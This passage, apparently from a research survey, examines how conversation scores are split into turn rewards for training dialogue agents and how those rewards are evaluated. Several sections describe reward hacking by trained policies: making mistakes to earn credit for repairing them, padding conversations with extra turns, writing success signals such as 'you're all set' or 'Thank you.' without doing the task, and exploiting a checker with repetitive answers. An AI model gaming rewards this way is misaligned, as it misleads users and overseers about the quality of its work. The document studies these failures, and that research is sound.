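Other methods also use hindsight, but differently. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from successful runs and raises or lowers each action's credit according to how necessary it was for the success. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, which trains agents with a critic that has information the policy lacks. When a program can check parts of the task, the language model only has to judge the rest. According to Zhang, one method that divides the work this way outperforms methods that use only automatic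 checks or only a language model. For the booking, a program could compare the city with the user's request, and the language model could judge whether the apology was appropriate.

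## Checking inferred turn rewards against human judgments

Every decomposition produces a number for each turn, right or wrong. To check the numbers, we first have to name the quantity they should measure. In the booking conversation, rewards meant to measure each turn's quality should resemble 2, 9 and 9, while rewards meant to measure the difference each turn made should resemble −1, +4 and +1. We call turn rewards faithful if they agree with independent estimates of the named quantity in conversations outside the training data. We name a specific quantity because a vaguer claim, such as that the rewards reflect how much each turn mattered, is hard to disprove when almost any numbers fit some sense of "mattered".

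### Weaker claims

Papers often support their turn rewards with evidence for a weaker claim, commonly that the rewards add up to the conversation's score. In the booking example, rewards of 6, 0 and 0 add up to the score but give all the credit to the turn with the wrong city.

Inferred turn rewards can look right to people without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and calls confusing the two dangerous. Turn rewards describe a conversation instead of a model's reasoning, but the same confusion is possible. Most readers would accept a difference of −4 for naming the wrong city because the mistake is obvious, but the booking would have scored only one point higher without that mistake.

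Worked examples mostly test whether inferred rewards look plausible. *TRACE* goes through five successful and five failed runs of a search agent. For each success, it highlights the tool call with the most credit, the one that most increased the likelihood of the right answer. A reader can usually find a reason why that call was useful, but won't notice a useful call that got no credit. Feng and colleagues present a furniture seller who admits that a dresser is missing a handle but says the handle is available. SAVOIR gives this reply a high score, which they explain by saying that it combines honesty with a solution. That is a sensible explanation, but it doesn't show what the buyer would have paid if the seller had said less.

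The third argument is that the rewards train a better policy. One-turn training compares replies to the same history, so adding 5 points to every possible reply in turn 3 would not change the trained policy. But it would change the booking's differences to −1, +4 and +6, making the confirmation wrongly appear to matter more than the correction.

Yu and colleagues write that turn labels don't strictly need to match human judgment if people and language models both confirm that the policy improved. That is a fair defence of a training method, but it doesn't show which utterances mattered. A reward that simply favoured long replies might also have produced part of the gain, since SOTOPIA-RL's utterances average 77 words, compared with 37 before reinforcement learning. The size of the gain depends on the judge. Adding relationship and knowledge labels to the goal labels raised the goal score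 from 7.21 to 7.81 according to GPT-4o, but only from 5.80 to 5.89 according to human raters, who saw 28 conversations per policy.

### Asking raters the right question

A direct test needs turn labels that were not used to train the model or choose its prompts and settings. For example, GELI's affect gap is not a direct test, because GELI was trained on the same kind of facial signal.

The question put to raters has to match what the inferred reward is claimed to measure. If it is the quality of a reply, raters should see the history and the reply but not the later turns. If it is the difference a turn made to the user's score, they should see the whole conversation and a specific replacement for that turn, such as a turn 1 with the right city, and estimate the score the user would have given instead. Their answers to the second question will be noisier because they have to imagine a conversation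 that never took place.

Even perfect rewards can fail this check if human raters are asked the wrong question. In the booking example, the true differences correlate with the quality ratings at 0.80. The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correlate with the same ratings at −0.94, even though they may accurately record what a model relied on.

Real ratings of single replies also differ from ratings of whole conversations. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected both kinds for the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku and for people in similar conversations. On a five-point scale, Meena's replies averaged 4.19 and the people's 3.85, but for whole conversations Meena averaged 4.11 and the people 4.60. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a reply can lead to a better conversation even if it isn't the best reply by itself. The choice of replies may also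 explain part of the reversal, because raters judged only three per conversation, and the paper describes these as hand-selected in one place and randomly sampled in another.

### Correlation within conversations

Correlating inferred rewards with turn labels across all turns in the dataset gives a misleading measure of how well they match. It mixes the ability to tell good conversations from bad ones, which the conversation score already provides, with the ability to tell good turns from bad ones within a conversation.

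In an example with two conversations of three turns each, one method ranks the turns of both conversations in exactly the wrong order, and another gives every turn its conversation's score.

| | Human ratings | Reversed rewards | Uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation that scored 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Conversation that scored 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Correlation over all six turns | – | 0.81 | 0.95 |
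| Correlation within conversations | – | −1 | undefined |

The pooled figure is high for both methods, although one is always wrong about the order of the turns and the other contains no information about it. To remove the differences between conversations, we subtract each conversation's average from its rewards and its ratings. With $r_{ct}$ for the reward and $y_{ct}$ for the human rating of turn $t$ in conversation $c$, and bars for the averages within a conversation,

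$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{c,t}(r_{ct}-\bar r_c)(y_{ct}-\bar y_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c,t}(r_{ct}-\bar r_c)^2\,\sum_{c,t}(y_{ct}-\bar y_c)^2}}.$$

Uniform rewards have no variation left after the subtraction, which is why their correlation is undefined. In practice we can count it as zero.

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have the same problem, since some sentences are harder to translate than others. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes the two solutions used at the field's main annual competition. One correlates metric scores with human scores across all translations together, and the other does so separately for each source sentence and averages the results. To find out which comparisons are fair, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues built "sentinel" metrics that lack essential information (*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, 2024). One sentinel reads only the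 source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and a sound test should rank it low (*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, 2025). According to *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), the sentinels showed that pooling all translations can make the comparison unfair. For conversations, the sentinel could be a baseline that gives every turn in a conversation the same reward.

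Differences between users also inflate pooled correlations. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark of personalised satisfaction, ratings copied from the same user's similar earlier turns, without assessing the new reply, correlated with the true ratings almost as well as the best evaluator's ratings did. The gap was wider for detecting dissatisfied turns, where copying had an F1 score of 0.24 and the best evaluator had 0.37.

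The per-sentence translation test is stricter than a correlation within conversations because it compares several translations of the same text. The equivalent test for an assistant compares several replies to the same conversation history. One-turn training with GRPO depends on this comparison, so a developer who wants rewards for training should also collect ratings of alternative replies.

### Ceilings and baselines

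A correlation of 0.5 can be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how well the raters agree. If two raters' labels correlate at $\rho$ and their errors are independent, then even perfect rewards can correlate with the average of $k$ raters at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, this ceiling is 0.71 with one rater and 0.91 with five. Agreement also has to be measured within conversations, because raters can easily agree on which conversations went badly and still disagree about individual turns.

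Published agreement figures are often too high for this purpose. Mehri and Eskenazi report a correlation of 0.82 between single raters and the average rating of a reply. Before calculating the correlation, they removed the rating furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. When five ratings aren't all equal, at least one is always that far away, so the rule deletes a rating whenever raters disagree. The paper also describes the average in two ways, one of which implies that it includes the rating being compared. If it does, five people answering at random would reach a correlation of about 0.45 even without the deletions.

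Inferred rewards are poor evidence that a method found the right turns unless they match human ratings better than turn position and reply length do. Numbering the booking's turns 1, 2 and 3 gives a "reward" that correlates at 0.87 with their quality ratings, because the mistake happened to come first. Reply length can correlate equally well if raters like detailed answers. The test also needs many conversations, since a random ranking of three turns is completely right one time in six.

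### Human checks of SAVOIR and SOTOPIA-RL

Feng and colleagues asked five experts to compare SAVOIR's rewards with SOTOPIA-RL's in 14 difficult scenarios. The experts judged which method assigned credit more fairly by giving higher scores to utterances that genuinely contributed to the goal. They preferred SAVOIR in 67.1% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL in 15.7%, which corresponds to 47 and 11 of 70 answers, one per expert and scenario.

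Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52. The experts' answers were therefore correlated, and the 70 answers provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. With 23 answers, SAVOIR's lead of 51 percentage points has a standard error of about 16 points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The preference is harder to interpret. The question is about contributions to the outcome, which suits the claim, but it doesn't specify an alternative to compare the utterance with. The experts also saw the rewards before judging them, so they could have accepted a high reward because they found a reason for it afterward. Feng and colleagues don't mention hiding from the experts which method produced which rewards. A choice between two methods also can't show that either is good, since SAVOIR could win and still rank the turns less accurately than simply ordering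 them by position would. Having the experts label the turns before seeing any rewards would have avoided most of these problems, and the labels could have been used to test other methods later.

Yu and colleagues had four people annotate every utterance in 20 dialogues. The people's labels correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 (average 0.71) and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93 (average 0.82). On average, then, GPT-4o agreed with a person somewhat less than another person did. After correction for disagreement among the annotators, GPT-4o's correlation with their common judgment is $0.71/\sqrt{0.82}$, or about 0.78.

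This is the stronger of the two checks, but the figure may be too high. Yu and colleagues don't state whether they calculated the correlations within dialogues. With only 20 dialogues, a few that went badly could considerably raise a correlation pooled across them. They also don't compare GPT-4o with a baseline. GPT-4o's prompt allows only low ratings once the goal has been reached. If the annotators followed the same rule, some of the agreement comes from recognising when the goal was reached rather than what achieved it. Yu and colleagues had also refined the prompt using earlier human annotations.

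In addition, the check covers GPT-4o's labels, but the policy learns from a smaller reward model whose only inputs are the history and the reply. Comparing that model's rewards with the same human labels would have taken little extra work and would have tested the rewards used in training.

### Planting faults, deleting turns and knowing the answer

A developer can test inferred turn rewards without raters by planting a fault in a known turn and checking whether that turn's reward drops more than the others. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on reward models for agents that work in many steps, rewrites a single turn to contain one of four faults: flawed reasoning, a misused tool, a misread result or outdated information. The flawed reasoning remains fluent, so a reward model can't detect it from odd wording. An agent using outdated information might reserve a table for four after the user has changed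 the number to two.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, planted errors in MultiWOZ dialogues by changing a requirement that the assistant had recorded, for example from the east of the city to the west. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, their method, Loci, considers everything the user might want and estimates how likely each recorded requirement is to have ruled out what they do want. The requirements it ranked as most suspicious came from a faulty turn in 75.8% of cases, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative. Always blaming the first turn with a requirement was right in 53.0% of cases, and always blaming the last in 51.3%, so a method must score well above these rates to show that it can locate errors.

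Loci looks for misunderstandings and doesn't infer rewards from scores, but the same test could be used on decompositions. This needs some extra preparation, because planting a fault in a clean booking makes the user's original score of 7 too high. Someone has to rescore the altered conversation, and the later turns have to respond to the fault. A trained reward model is easier to test because it doesn't take the score as input.

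A model that rates only the quality of each turn would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't prove that rewards measure effects on the outcome. A developer can check this by planting some faults that don't affect the outcome, such as a wrong opening time for a restaurant that the user has already rejected. A quality rating for that turn should fall, but a reward that measures the turn's effect on the outcome should stay near zero. Planted faults also don't test whether helpful turns get enough credit.

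Deletion tests also cover helpful turns. If the rewards measure effects, replacing the highest-ranked turns with neutral replies should lower the score more than replacing random turns, and replacing the lowest-ranked turns should raise it. In the booking, the attention weights rank the slip highest, but replacing it with a neutral reply raises the judge's score only from 6 to 7, while replacing the correction lowers it from 6 to 1. (The correction's difference of +4 compares it with a repeated mistake instead of a neutral reply.) However, leave-one-out contributions pass this test automatically if the same judge scores the altered conversations, because the test repeats the calculation that produced them. A different judge or real continuations would make the test informative.

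Morosini and colleagues had no error labels for free-form games of twenty questions with a simulated user, so they compared methods by continuing the games. They checked each method's most suspicious turn with the user, removed it if it was wrong, and let the game continue. Recovery took an average of 12.0 further exchanges with Loci's ranking and 20.2 with the next best method, which always checked the latest turn first. Loci also needed 41% fewer exchanges than when the 8-billion-parameter model that had played the game looked for its own misinterpretations. This is a reason for caution when one language model both holds the conversations and divides their scores among turns, although larger models may do better.

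In synthetic tasks, the true rewards are known exactly. Using treasure tasks, Early and colleagues showed that a model can predict totals well but step rewards badly. Making the simulated user realistic is difficult, however. A method that fits sums will do well if the user's score is a sum, so the test should include users who break that assumption, such as those who judge only the worst turn and the ending. Different turn rewards can also have the same sum. If the true rewards are −2, +2 and +6, inferred rewards of 2, 2 and 2 are unfaithful but may be harmless in whole-conversation training. A developer who cares only about such training should compare the total rewards from each turn to the end of the conversation, across different replies to the same history.

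None of these tests is conclusive on its own. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Rewards that pass both a planted-fault test and a deletion test with an independent judge deserve more trust than rewards that pass only one.

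### Datasets with ratings at both levels

Testing a decomposition against human ratings requires conversations with both an overall score and turn labels. The Alexa data described earlier include users' session ratings and expert Response Quality labels, so they suit a test of whether inferred rewards reflect the quality of each turn. Two other datasets also have ratings at both levels.

Mehri and Eskenazi's FED dataset contains 124 conversations with five raters each. The raters scored replies overall and on eight qualities, such as relevance and correctness, so the dataset can show which qualities a turn reward correlates with. It is too small to train a reward model, but it can test methods that need no training on the scores, such as asking a language model to divide a conversation's score among its turns. With three rated replies per conversation, a correlation within conversations would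 have a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish a useful method from a useless one but too large to rank two good ones.

*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much larger dataset, User Satisfaction Simulation (USS). Its 6,800 dialogues include customer service chats, bookings and film recommendations. Hired annotators rated satisfaction at 99,569 points in these dialogues and also rated each dialogue as a whole, so a developer could train on the dialogue ratings and test on the turn ratings. But 83% of the turn ratings are 3 out of 5, even though Sun and colleagues selected dialogues with signs of negative emotion. A model that always predicts 3 would therefore be right 83% of the time. An average dialogue has about 15 rated points, and only two or three of them differ from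 3, so the correlation within conversations depends on a small part of the data.

In USS, annotators rated satisfaction just before each user message, based on the conversation so far, so each rating applies to the reply before that message and may reflect annoyance from earlier turns. The rating doesn't measure how much the reply changed the final score. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.57 after Sun and colleagues removed those who disagreed with the rest.

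In both datasets, the raters had not taken part in the conversations, and they rated the individual turns before giving an overall rating. They probably based the overall rating on their turn ratings. Users who give a single score at the end haven't rated each turn first, so splitting the overall score into turn rewards may work better on these datasets than on scores from real users.

How well a method appears to work can depend on the dataset. *ChatChecker* (2025) had GPT-4o rate whole conversations, and the model's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.68 in FED but at only 0.22 to 0.27 in three parts of USS. The tasks differ between the datasets, and ratings that cluster around the middle of a scale are also harder to predict.

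In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the 90 users who held the conversations rated the 6,474 turns themselves and gave reasons for low ratings. These data can test whether turn rewards reflect a particular user's satisfaction with a reply. However, the evaluation uses only turn ratings, and testing decomposition would also require each user's score for the whole conversation.

No published study appears to have compared several decomposition methods on the same human turn labels. The experts' choice between SAVOIR and SOTOPIA-RL comes closest, but it covers only two methods and left no labels for testing a third. Existing data would allow a broader comparison. *DynaEval* (2021) compared several automatic dialogue evaluators on FED at both the turn and dialogue levels, though it tried different ways of combining turn scores into a dialogue score and reported the best result for each evaluator.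 A study of decompositions should fix such choices in advance. USS could supply the training scores for fitted sums, multiple-instance models and attention, with uniform rewards, turn position and reply length as baselines. This would test how well the inferred rewards match users' satisfaction with replies. To test how well they match each reply's effect on the conversation score, researchers would have to show users alternative replies at a few turns of a conversation they had just rated and ask what score they would have given instead.

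## How errors in turn rewards change the trained policy

Turn rewards can disagree with human ratings and still train a good policy, because training uses only the differences in reward between replies the policy could choose. An error does damage when it gives a worse reply the higher reward. An error that is harmless in whole-conversation training can determine which reply the policy learns to prefer in one-turn training.

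### The same rewards under two kinds of training

One set of rewards for the booking gives each turn 2 points. Another gives the turns −2, +2 and +1, which are the changes in a predicted score that started at 5. To see what the policy would learn about turn 1 from each set, we also need rewards for the clean booking, which scored 7. Suppose its two turns get 2 and 5 in the first set, and +1 and +1 in the second.

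| First reply | Own reward, first set | Total, first set | Own reward, second set | Total, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong city | 2 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Right city | 2 | 7 | +1 | 2 |

Whole-conversation training compares the totals. The total for the right city is one point higher in both sets, so training on either set has the same effect. The totals in the second set are 5 points lower, but that gap is the same whatever the reply. The rest of the difference between the sets is a potential, which is harmless here according to the shaping theorem.

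One-turn training compares only the replies' own rewards. In the first set the two replies tie, so training does not discourage the assistant from naming the wrong city. In the second set the right city leads by 3 points, three times the true difference. Rewards of (6, 0, 0) for the booking with the slip and (3, 4) for the clean one also have the right totals, but one-turn training on them would teach the assistant to name the wrong city.

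GELI and SOTOPIA-RL both use one-turn training. Lee and colleagues draw histories from about 100,000 pairs of history and utterance in CANDOR, and train Llama 2 to maximise the expected reward of its next reply. The model never continues a conversation that its own reply has changed. Yu and colleagues similarly split simulated conversations into single replies. They argue that the policy still learns to plan ahead because the reward model's labels come from whole dialogues. That works only if each label measures what the reply led to later. A loss that fits only the totals, like the one used in randomized return decomposition (RRD), doesn't ensure this.

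A potential can slow learning even in whole-conversation training. It shifts the reward totals of all replies to the same history equally, but many methods compare conversations that share only their opening request. By turn 5 these conversations have different histories, so their totals shift by different amounts. This adds noise to the comparison without favouring any reply on average, so the policy needs more conversations to learn the same thing.

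### A bound on the damage

For whole-conversation training, we can calculate how much a given reward error could harm the trained policy. Suppose a conversation has at most $T$ turns, and every learned turn reward is within $e$ of the true one on all histories that the assistant could reach. Since potentials are harmless, we can take the "true" rewards to be whichever set with the right totals is closest to the learned ones. The predicted total of any conversation is then off by at most $Te$. A policy's score is its average total, so its predicted score $\hat J(\pi)$ is also within $Te$ of its true score $J(\pi)$.

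Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest predicted score. Then

$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi^*) + Te \;\le\; \hat J(\hat\pi) + Te \;\le\; J(\hat\pi) + 2Te.$$

If a conversation has $T$ turns and each turn reward is off by at most $e$, the chosen policy is at most $2Te$ worse than the best one. For 20 turns and an error of 0.1 points per turn, the bound is 4 points on a ten-point scale.

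This worst case is more likely than it sounds. Training searches for replies with high predicted rewards, so it tends to find ones with positive errors, which add up. If the 20 errors were instead independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of 0.45 points in the total.

One-turn training has a similar bound but requires a stricter assumption. Each turn reward must be within $e$ of the reply's effect on the expected final score when a fixed policy $\mu$ writes the rest of the conversation. The only harmless offset is one shared by all replies to the same history. Choosing the reply with the highest reward then loses at most $2e$ per turn, so the new policy is at most $2Te$ worse than $\mu$. The guarantee is also weaker because it compares the new policy with $\mu$ instead of the best policy.

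A good fit on logged conversations doesn't establish either premise, because the fit is an average over the logged replies, while $e$ is a maximum over every reply the policy might write. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates one reply in 1,000 by 5 points. Its mean squared error per turn is only 0.025, but if a policy learns to write the overrated reply 20 times in a row, its total reward will be 100 points too high.

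Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. Their reward model had an F1 of 57.5 for locating the first error in ProcessBench solutions, against 56.5 for the previous best model. Yet it gave high rewards to answers such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", and the policy learned to write them. The reward model reads from left to right, so it treats "Thank you." as a harmless first step and cannot take into account that no solution follows. ProcessBench doesn't test for this because it contains genuine attempts at a solution.

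### Three ways to earn reward without helping

*Making a mistake in order to repair it* increases reward only in whole-conversation training, because the mistake has to receive credit for the later repair. With the leave-one-out contributions for the booking, the slip and its correction together earned +4. One-turn training still gives the assistant no reason to make the mistake, but the assistant may learn to apologise needlessly. This will happen if the reward model gives apologies high scores largely regardless of whether anything went wrong.

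Basing each turn's reward on the change in one tracked quantity removes the incentive to cause a problem and then fix it. In the emotional conversations of Zhu and colleagues, for example, a simulated user's negative emotion might rise from 40 to 60 after a tactless reply and fall back to 40 after an apology. The two turns get rewards of −0.1 and +0.1, which sum to zero.

*Adding turns* also happens only when the policy is trained on whole conversations. If an ordinary turn earns 0.5 points, seven needless questions earn 3.5 points, more than the 3 points separating a clean booking from a perfect score. Subtracting the average score before fitting makes an average turn in the log worth zero. But the policy improves during training, and once its ordinary turns are better than those in the log, every extra turn earns a positive reward again.

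When the average turn reward is negative, a policy gains by finishing early. Cheng and colleagues saw a version of this when they subtracted a baseline at every step of a solution. Solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step.

Both kinds of training reward a policy for *producing signs of success*. Cheerful closings such as "Wonderful, you're all set!" occur mostly in conversations that went well, so a reward model fitted to the log will give them high rewards. Once the policy is rewarded for the closing, it stops being a useful sign, because the policy can write it whether or not the booking exists. Thanks have to come from the user, but an assistant can prompt them by asking whether it has been helpful, and polite users will usually say yes. Reassurance works the same way. In an example from Kang and colleagues, Maya asks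 her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch, and Leo offers to take over. The offer sounds kind, but Maya can present the pitch herself and only wanted him to review a slide.

### What happened to trained policies

The GELI studies provide the most direct evidence on rewards inferred from conversation scores alone. In the first study, crowdworkers rated Llama 2 trained on RRD's rewards below the untrained model on all eight criteria. They were willing to talk again to the RRD-trained model after 11% of its replies, compared with 28% for the untrained model. On the SODA dialogues, 47% of the RRD-trained model's replies made sense, compared with 90% of the untrained model's.

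*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* found the same pattern on CANDOR with nine criteria. The RRD version's replies created an emotional connection 2.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the untrained model. On emotional support conversations, the RRD version did slightly better on connection and interest but worse on the other seven criteria.

Both studies report the same fit error for RRD to the third decimal place, so the two policies probably learned from the same reward model, and their failures are not independent. Each study also trained its policy only once. But the drop is large and appears on most criteria, so an unlucky sample of replies probably doesn't explain it.

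Reward models that fit the ratings better did not necessarily produce better policies. In the first study, RRD had the lowest fit error but produced the policy that crowdworkers least wanted to talk to again. A reward model trained only on listeners' facial expressions had the highest error of the reward models used for training, but its policy nearly matched the untrained one, with 26% of its replies making crowdworkers want to talk again. GELI, which combines the ratings with facial expressions, fits the ratings about as well as RRD does, but 42% of its policy's replies made crowdworkers want to talk again.

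In one published example, a user describes renewing a prescription by phone, and the RRD version's reply begins "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it, um" and continues in the same manner, saying almost nothing. Agreement and filler words are common in warm conversations, so the policy may have learned to produce these signs of success, but one example can't settle it, and GELI's reply to the same user also contains several fillers. The study's table also includes a "GELI score", apparently the average reward that the GELI reward model gives to each policy's replies. It is 0.507 for the RRD version and 0.493 for the untrained model. If that reading is right, even the better reward model gave higher rewards on average to the replies that people liked less.

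Whole-conversation training can fail quickly when it sums imperfect rewards. In their mathematics experiments, Cheng and colleagues used a reward model trained on human labels for each step, which are much more informative than a conversation score. Training with summed rewards still collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

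SOTOPIA-RL is the best case for one-turn training on inferred rewards. Yu and colleagues tested it for *reward hacking*, which they define as a gain that depends on one partner or one judge, or that people don't notice. The gain persisted with five different partner models and five different judge models. They also asked people to rate how well the characters reached their goals:

| Policy | Goal score, GPT-4o | Goal score, people |
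|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method based on imitation | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Trained on goal labels | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Trained on goal, relationship and knowledge labels | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy did not hack its reward. The table supports this for the first step, where the gain was 0.39 in the human evaluation and 0.37 in GPT-4o's. In the second step, the human evaluation showed hardly any further gain. The human figures come from few conversations, so the true gain could be larger, but most of the gain in GPT-4o's evaluation of that step may come from something that only language models rate highly. Agreement among five judge models doesn't rule this out, because they may share preferences.

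### Keeping the outcome and moving the credit

The safest remedy is to use inferred turn rewards only as a potential added to a trusted outcome reward, so that errors can slow learning without changing the goal. Kang and colleagues do this in their paired scenarios. Their outcome reward gives 80% of its weight to whether the agreed plan works and 20% to whether the conversation supports it. The potential depends on the agent's provisional plans and never exceeds 0.35.

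In their ablations, shuffling the credit among the turns lowered the success rate from 28.3% to 26.3%, still above the 25.0% from PPO with the outcome alone. We would expect this if wrong credit in this form only wastes effort, although the differences amount to three to eight tasks out of 240. The benefit of correct credit is also modest. When the trained agent talked to a copy of itself, its lead over PPO shrank to 1.1 points. In a separate test on negotiations over camping supplies, agents reached agreement in 64% of dialogues with the method, compared with 60% with PPO.

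Zhu and colleagues also preserve the outcome reward and centre the turn credit so that it only redistributes reward among turns. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from −22.4 to +22.4 on their benchmark, where 0 means that the simulated user ended in the state they began in. The baseline is the untrained model, so the gain includes whatever training on the outcome alone would have achieved.

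### Refitting the reward model during training

A reward model goes out of date when the policy starts to write replies that the log doesn't contain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, therefore refit theirs throughout training. Their method, ITPO, starts with a second copy of the policy, $\pi_\phi$, and defines the reward of turn $k$ as

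$$\hat r_k = \beta \sum_{i} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i} \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{k,i} \mid \cdot)},$$

where $y_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the reply, the dot stands for all the text before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. After each batch of new conversations, training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards predicts the outcomes. If the policy discovers a reply that the reward model overrates, the disappointing outcomes of the next conversations push that reward down.

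Refitting makes the scale of the rewards drift from one update to the next. A normalised version converts the turn rewards into positive weights that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the actual outcome. The results in the table are from a 3-billion-parameter model with simulated users. The training method compares each conversation with others that start with the same request.

| Source of turn rewards | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
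|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Conversation score for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split of the score | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Split by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The normalised version did best on all three tasks. Its advantage over sharing the score was largest in document writing, at 7.5 points. The training behind this table uses each turn's own reward without those of later turns. Shares of a score therefore worked well in one-turn training here, even though they did poorly in SOTOPIA-RL. A stable scale may matter more when the reward model keeps changing.

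Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 of the conversations, and the normalised rewards matched 48 of their 64 choices. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, and guessing would have matched 16. The rewards therefore contain information about individual turns, but less than a strong language model can get from reading the transcript.

ITPO needs a new score for every conversation the policy has during training. A simulated user and an automatic judge can supply thousands of these scores, but real users supply them slowly. A developer with only an old log has no new scores and can't refit the reward model.

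### Mixing the two kinds of training

Another option is to train each reply partly on its own reward and partly on the rewards from that turn to the end. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, an approach whose code is named MAPO, do this for emotional support. A judge model tracks how far a simulated user is from feeling fully supported, and each reply's reward $r_t$ is the reduction in that distance. With $R_t$ for the discounted sum of rewards from turn $t$ onwards, the advantage is

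$$A_t = \tfrac12\,\frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \tfrac12\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R_t$ at the same turn number across four conversations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of $r_t$ over all turns of the four conversations. The two parts need separate scales because $R_t$ changes systematically with the turn number, while $r_t$ does not.

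The mixture did better than either part alone. The table gives scores on EMPA, the benchmark from which the training environment was adapted, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 13.3 | 68.9 |
| GRPO on conversation totals | 28.2 | 33.7 | 73.6 |
| Each reply's own reward | 50.3 | 36.9 | 78.3 |
| Mixture | 58.2 | 41.5 | 84.2 |

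One-turn training beat training on the totals for all three models, so it can work well. It did so here because each reward measured an observed change in the user's state, and the replies' immediate effects predicted the final result well. Replacing the judge model changed the scores by at most 2.7 points. But these rewards come from a judge that assesses every turn, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to obtain in many real settings. The experiment also doesn't show that a mixture would work with rewards inferred from one score.

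### Minimum rewards and drift penalties

Replacing the sum of rewards with the minimum limits how much a policy can gain from many small reward errors. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this change delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Training remained stable for more than 200 updates and raised the average result from 39.5 to 49.3, but around update 270, the learned rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

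Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one set of competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, so the more stable training is the better argument for the checks. Training with the sum still collapsed at update 25, with or without the checks. The model can also exploit the checker. In another run with larger step rewards, it found long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

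Nearly all of these methods also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one-turn training with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(h,a)/\beta\big).$$

An error of $e$ in the reward of one reply multiplies the odds of that reply by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Suppose the starting model writes a certain reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5 points but otherwise scores all replies equally. The trained policy then writes that reply 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

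The drift penalty reduces the effect of correct and incorrect rewards by the same factor, so it can't separate good advice from bad. This is a particular problem for flat rewards like RRD's, which differ by only about 0.15 points from turn to turn. The penalty has to be weak for such small differences to change the policy at all, and a weak penalty also lets errors change it. The policy trained on RRD's rewards alone and the one trained on summed step rewards in mathematics both failed despite a drift penalty.

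### The case for using the conversation score alone

A developer can avoid decomposition errors by not decomposing the score. Training on the score alone pursues what the user actually rated, and it need not treat all turns alike. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how a reward at the end, combined with a learned forecast of it, produces credit for each turn. Let $V_t$ be the forecast just before the reply in turn $t$, and let $V_{T+1}$ stand for the actual score $S$. Then

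$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count.

In the booking example, the forecasts before the three replies were 6.6, 5.3 and 5.5, and the score was 6. With $\lambda = 0$, each reply gets credit only for its own change in forecast, which gives −1.3, +0.2 and +0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel and $A_t = S - V_t$, which gives −0.6, +0.7 and +0.5. An error in the forecast then shifts the credit of all replies to the same history equally, so it can't change which reply gets more. But the credit is noisier, because it again includes everything that happened later. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise but makes the credit depend more on the forecasts.

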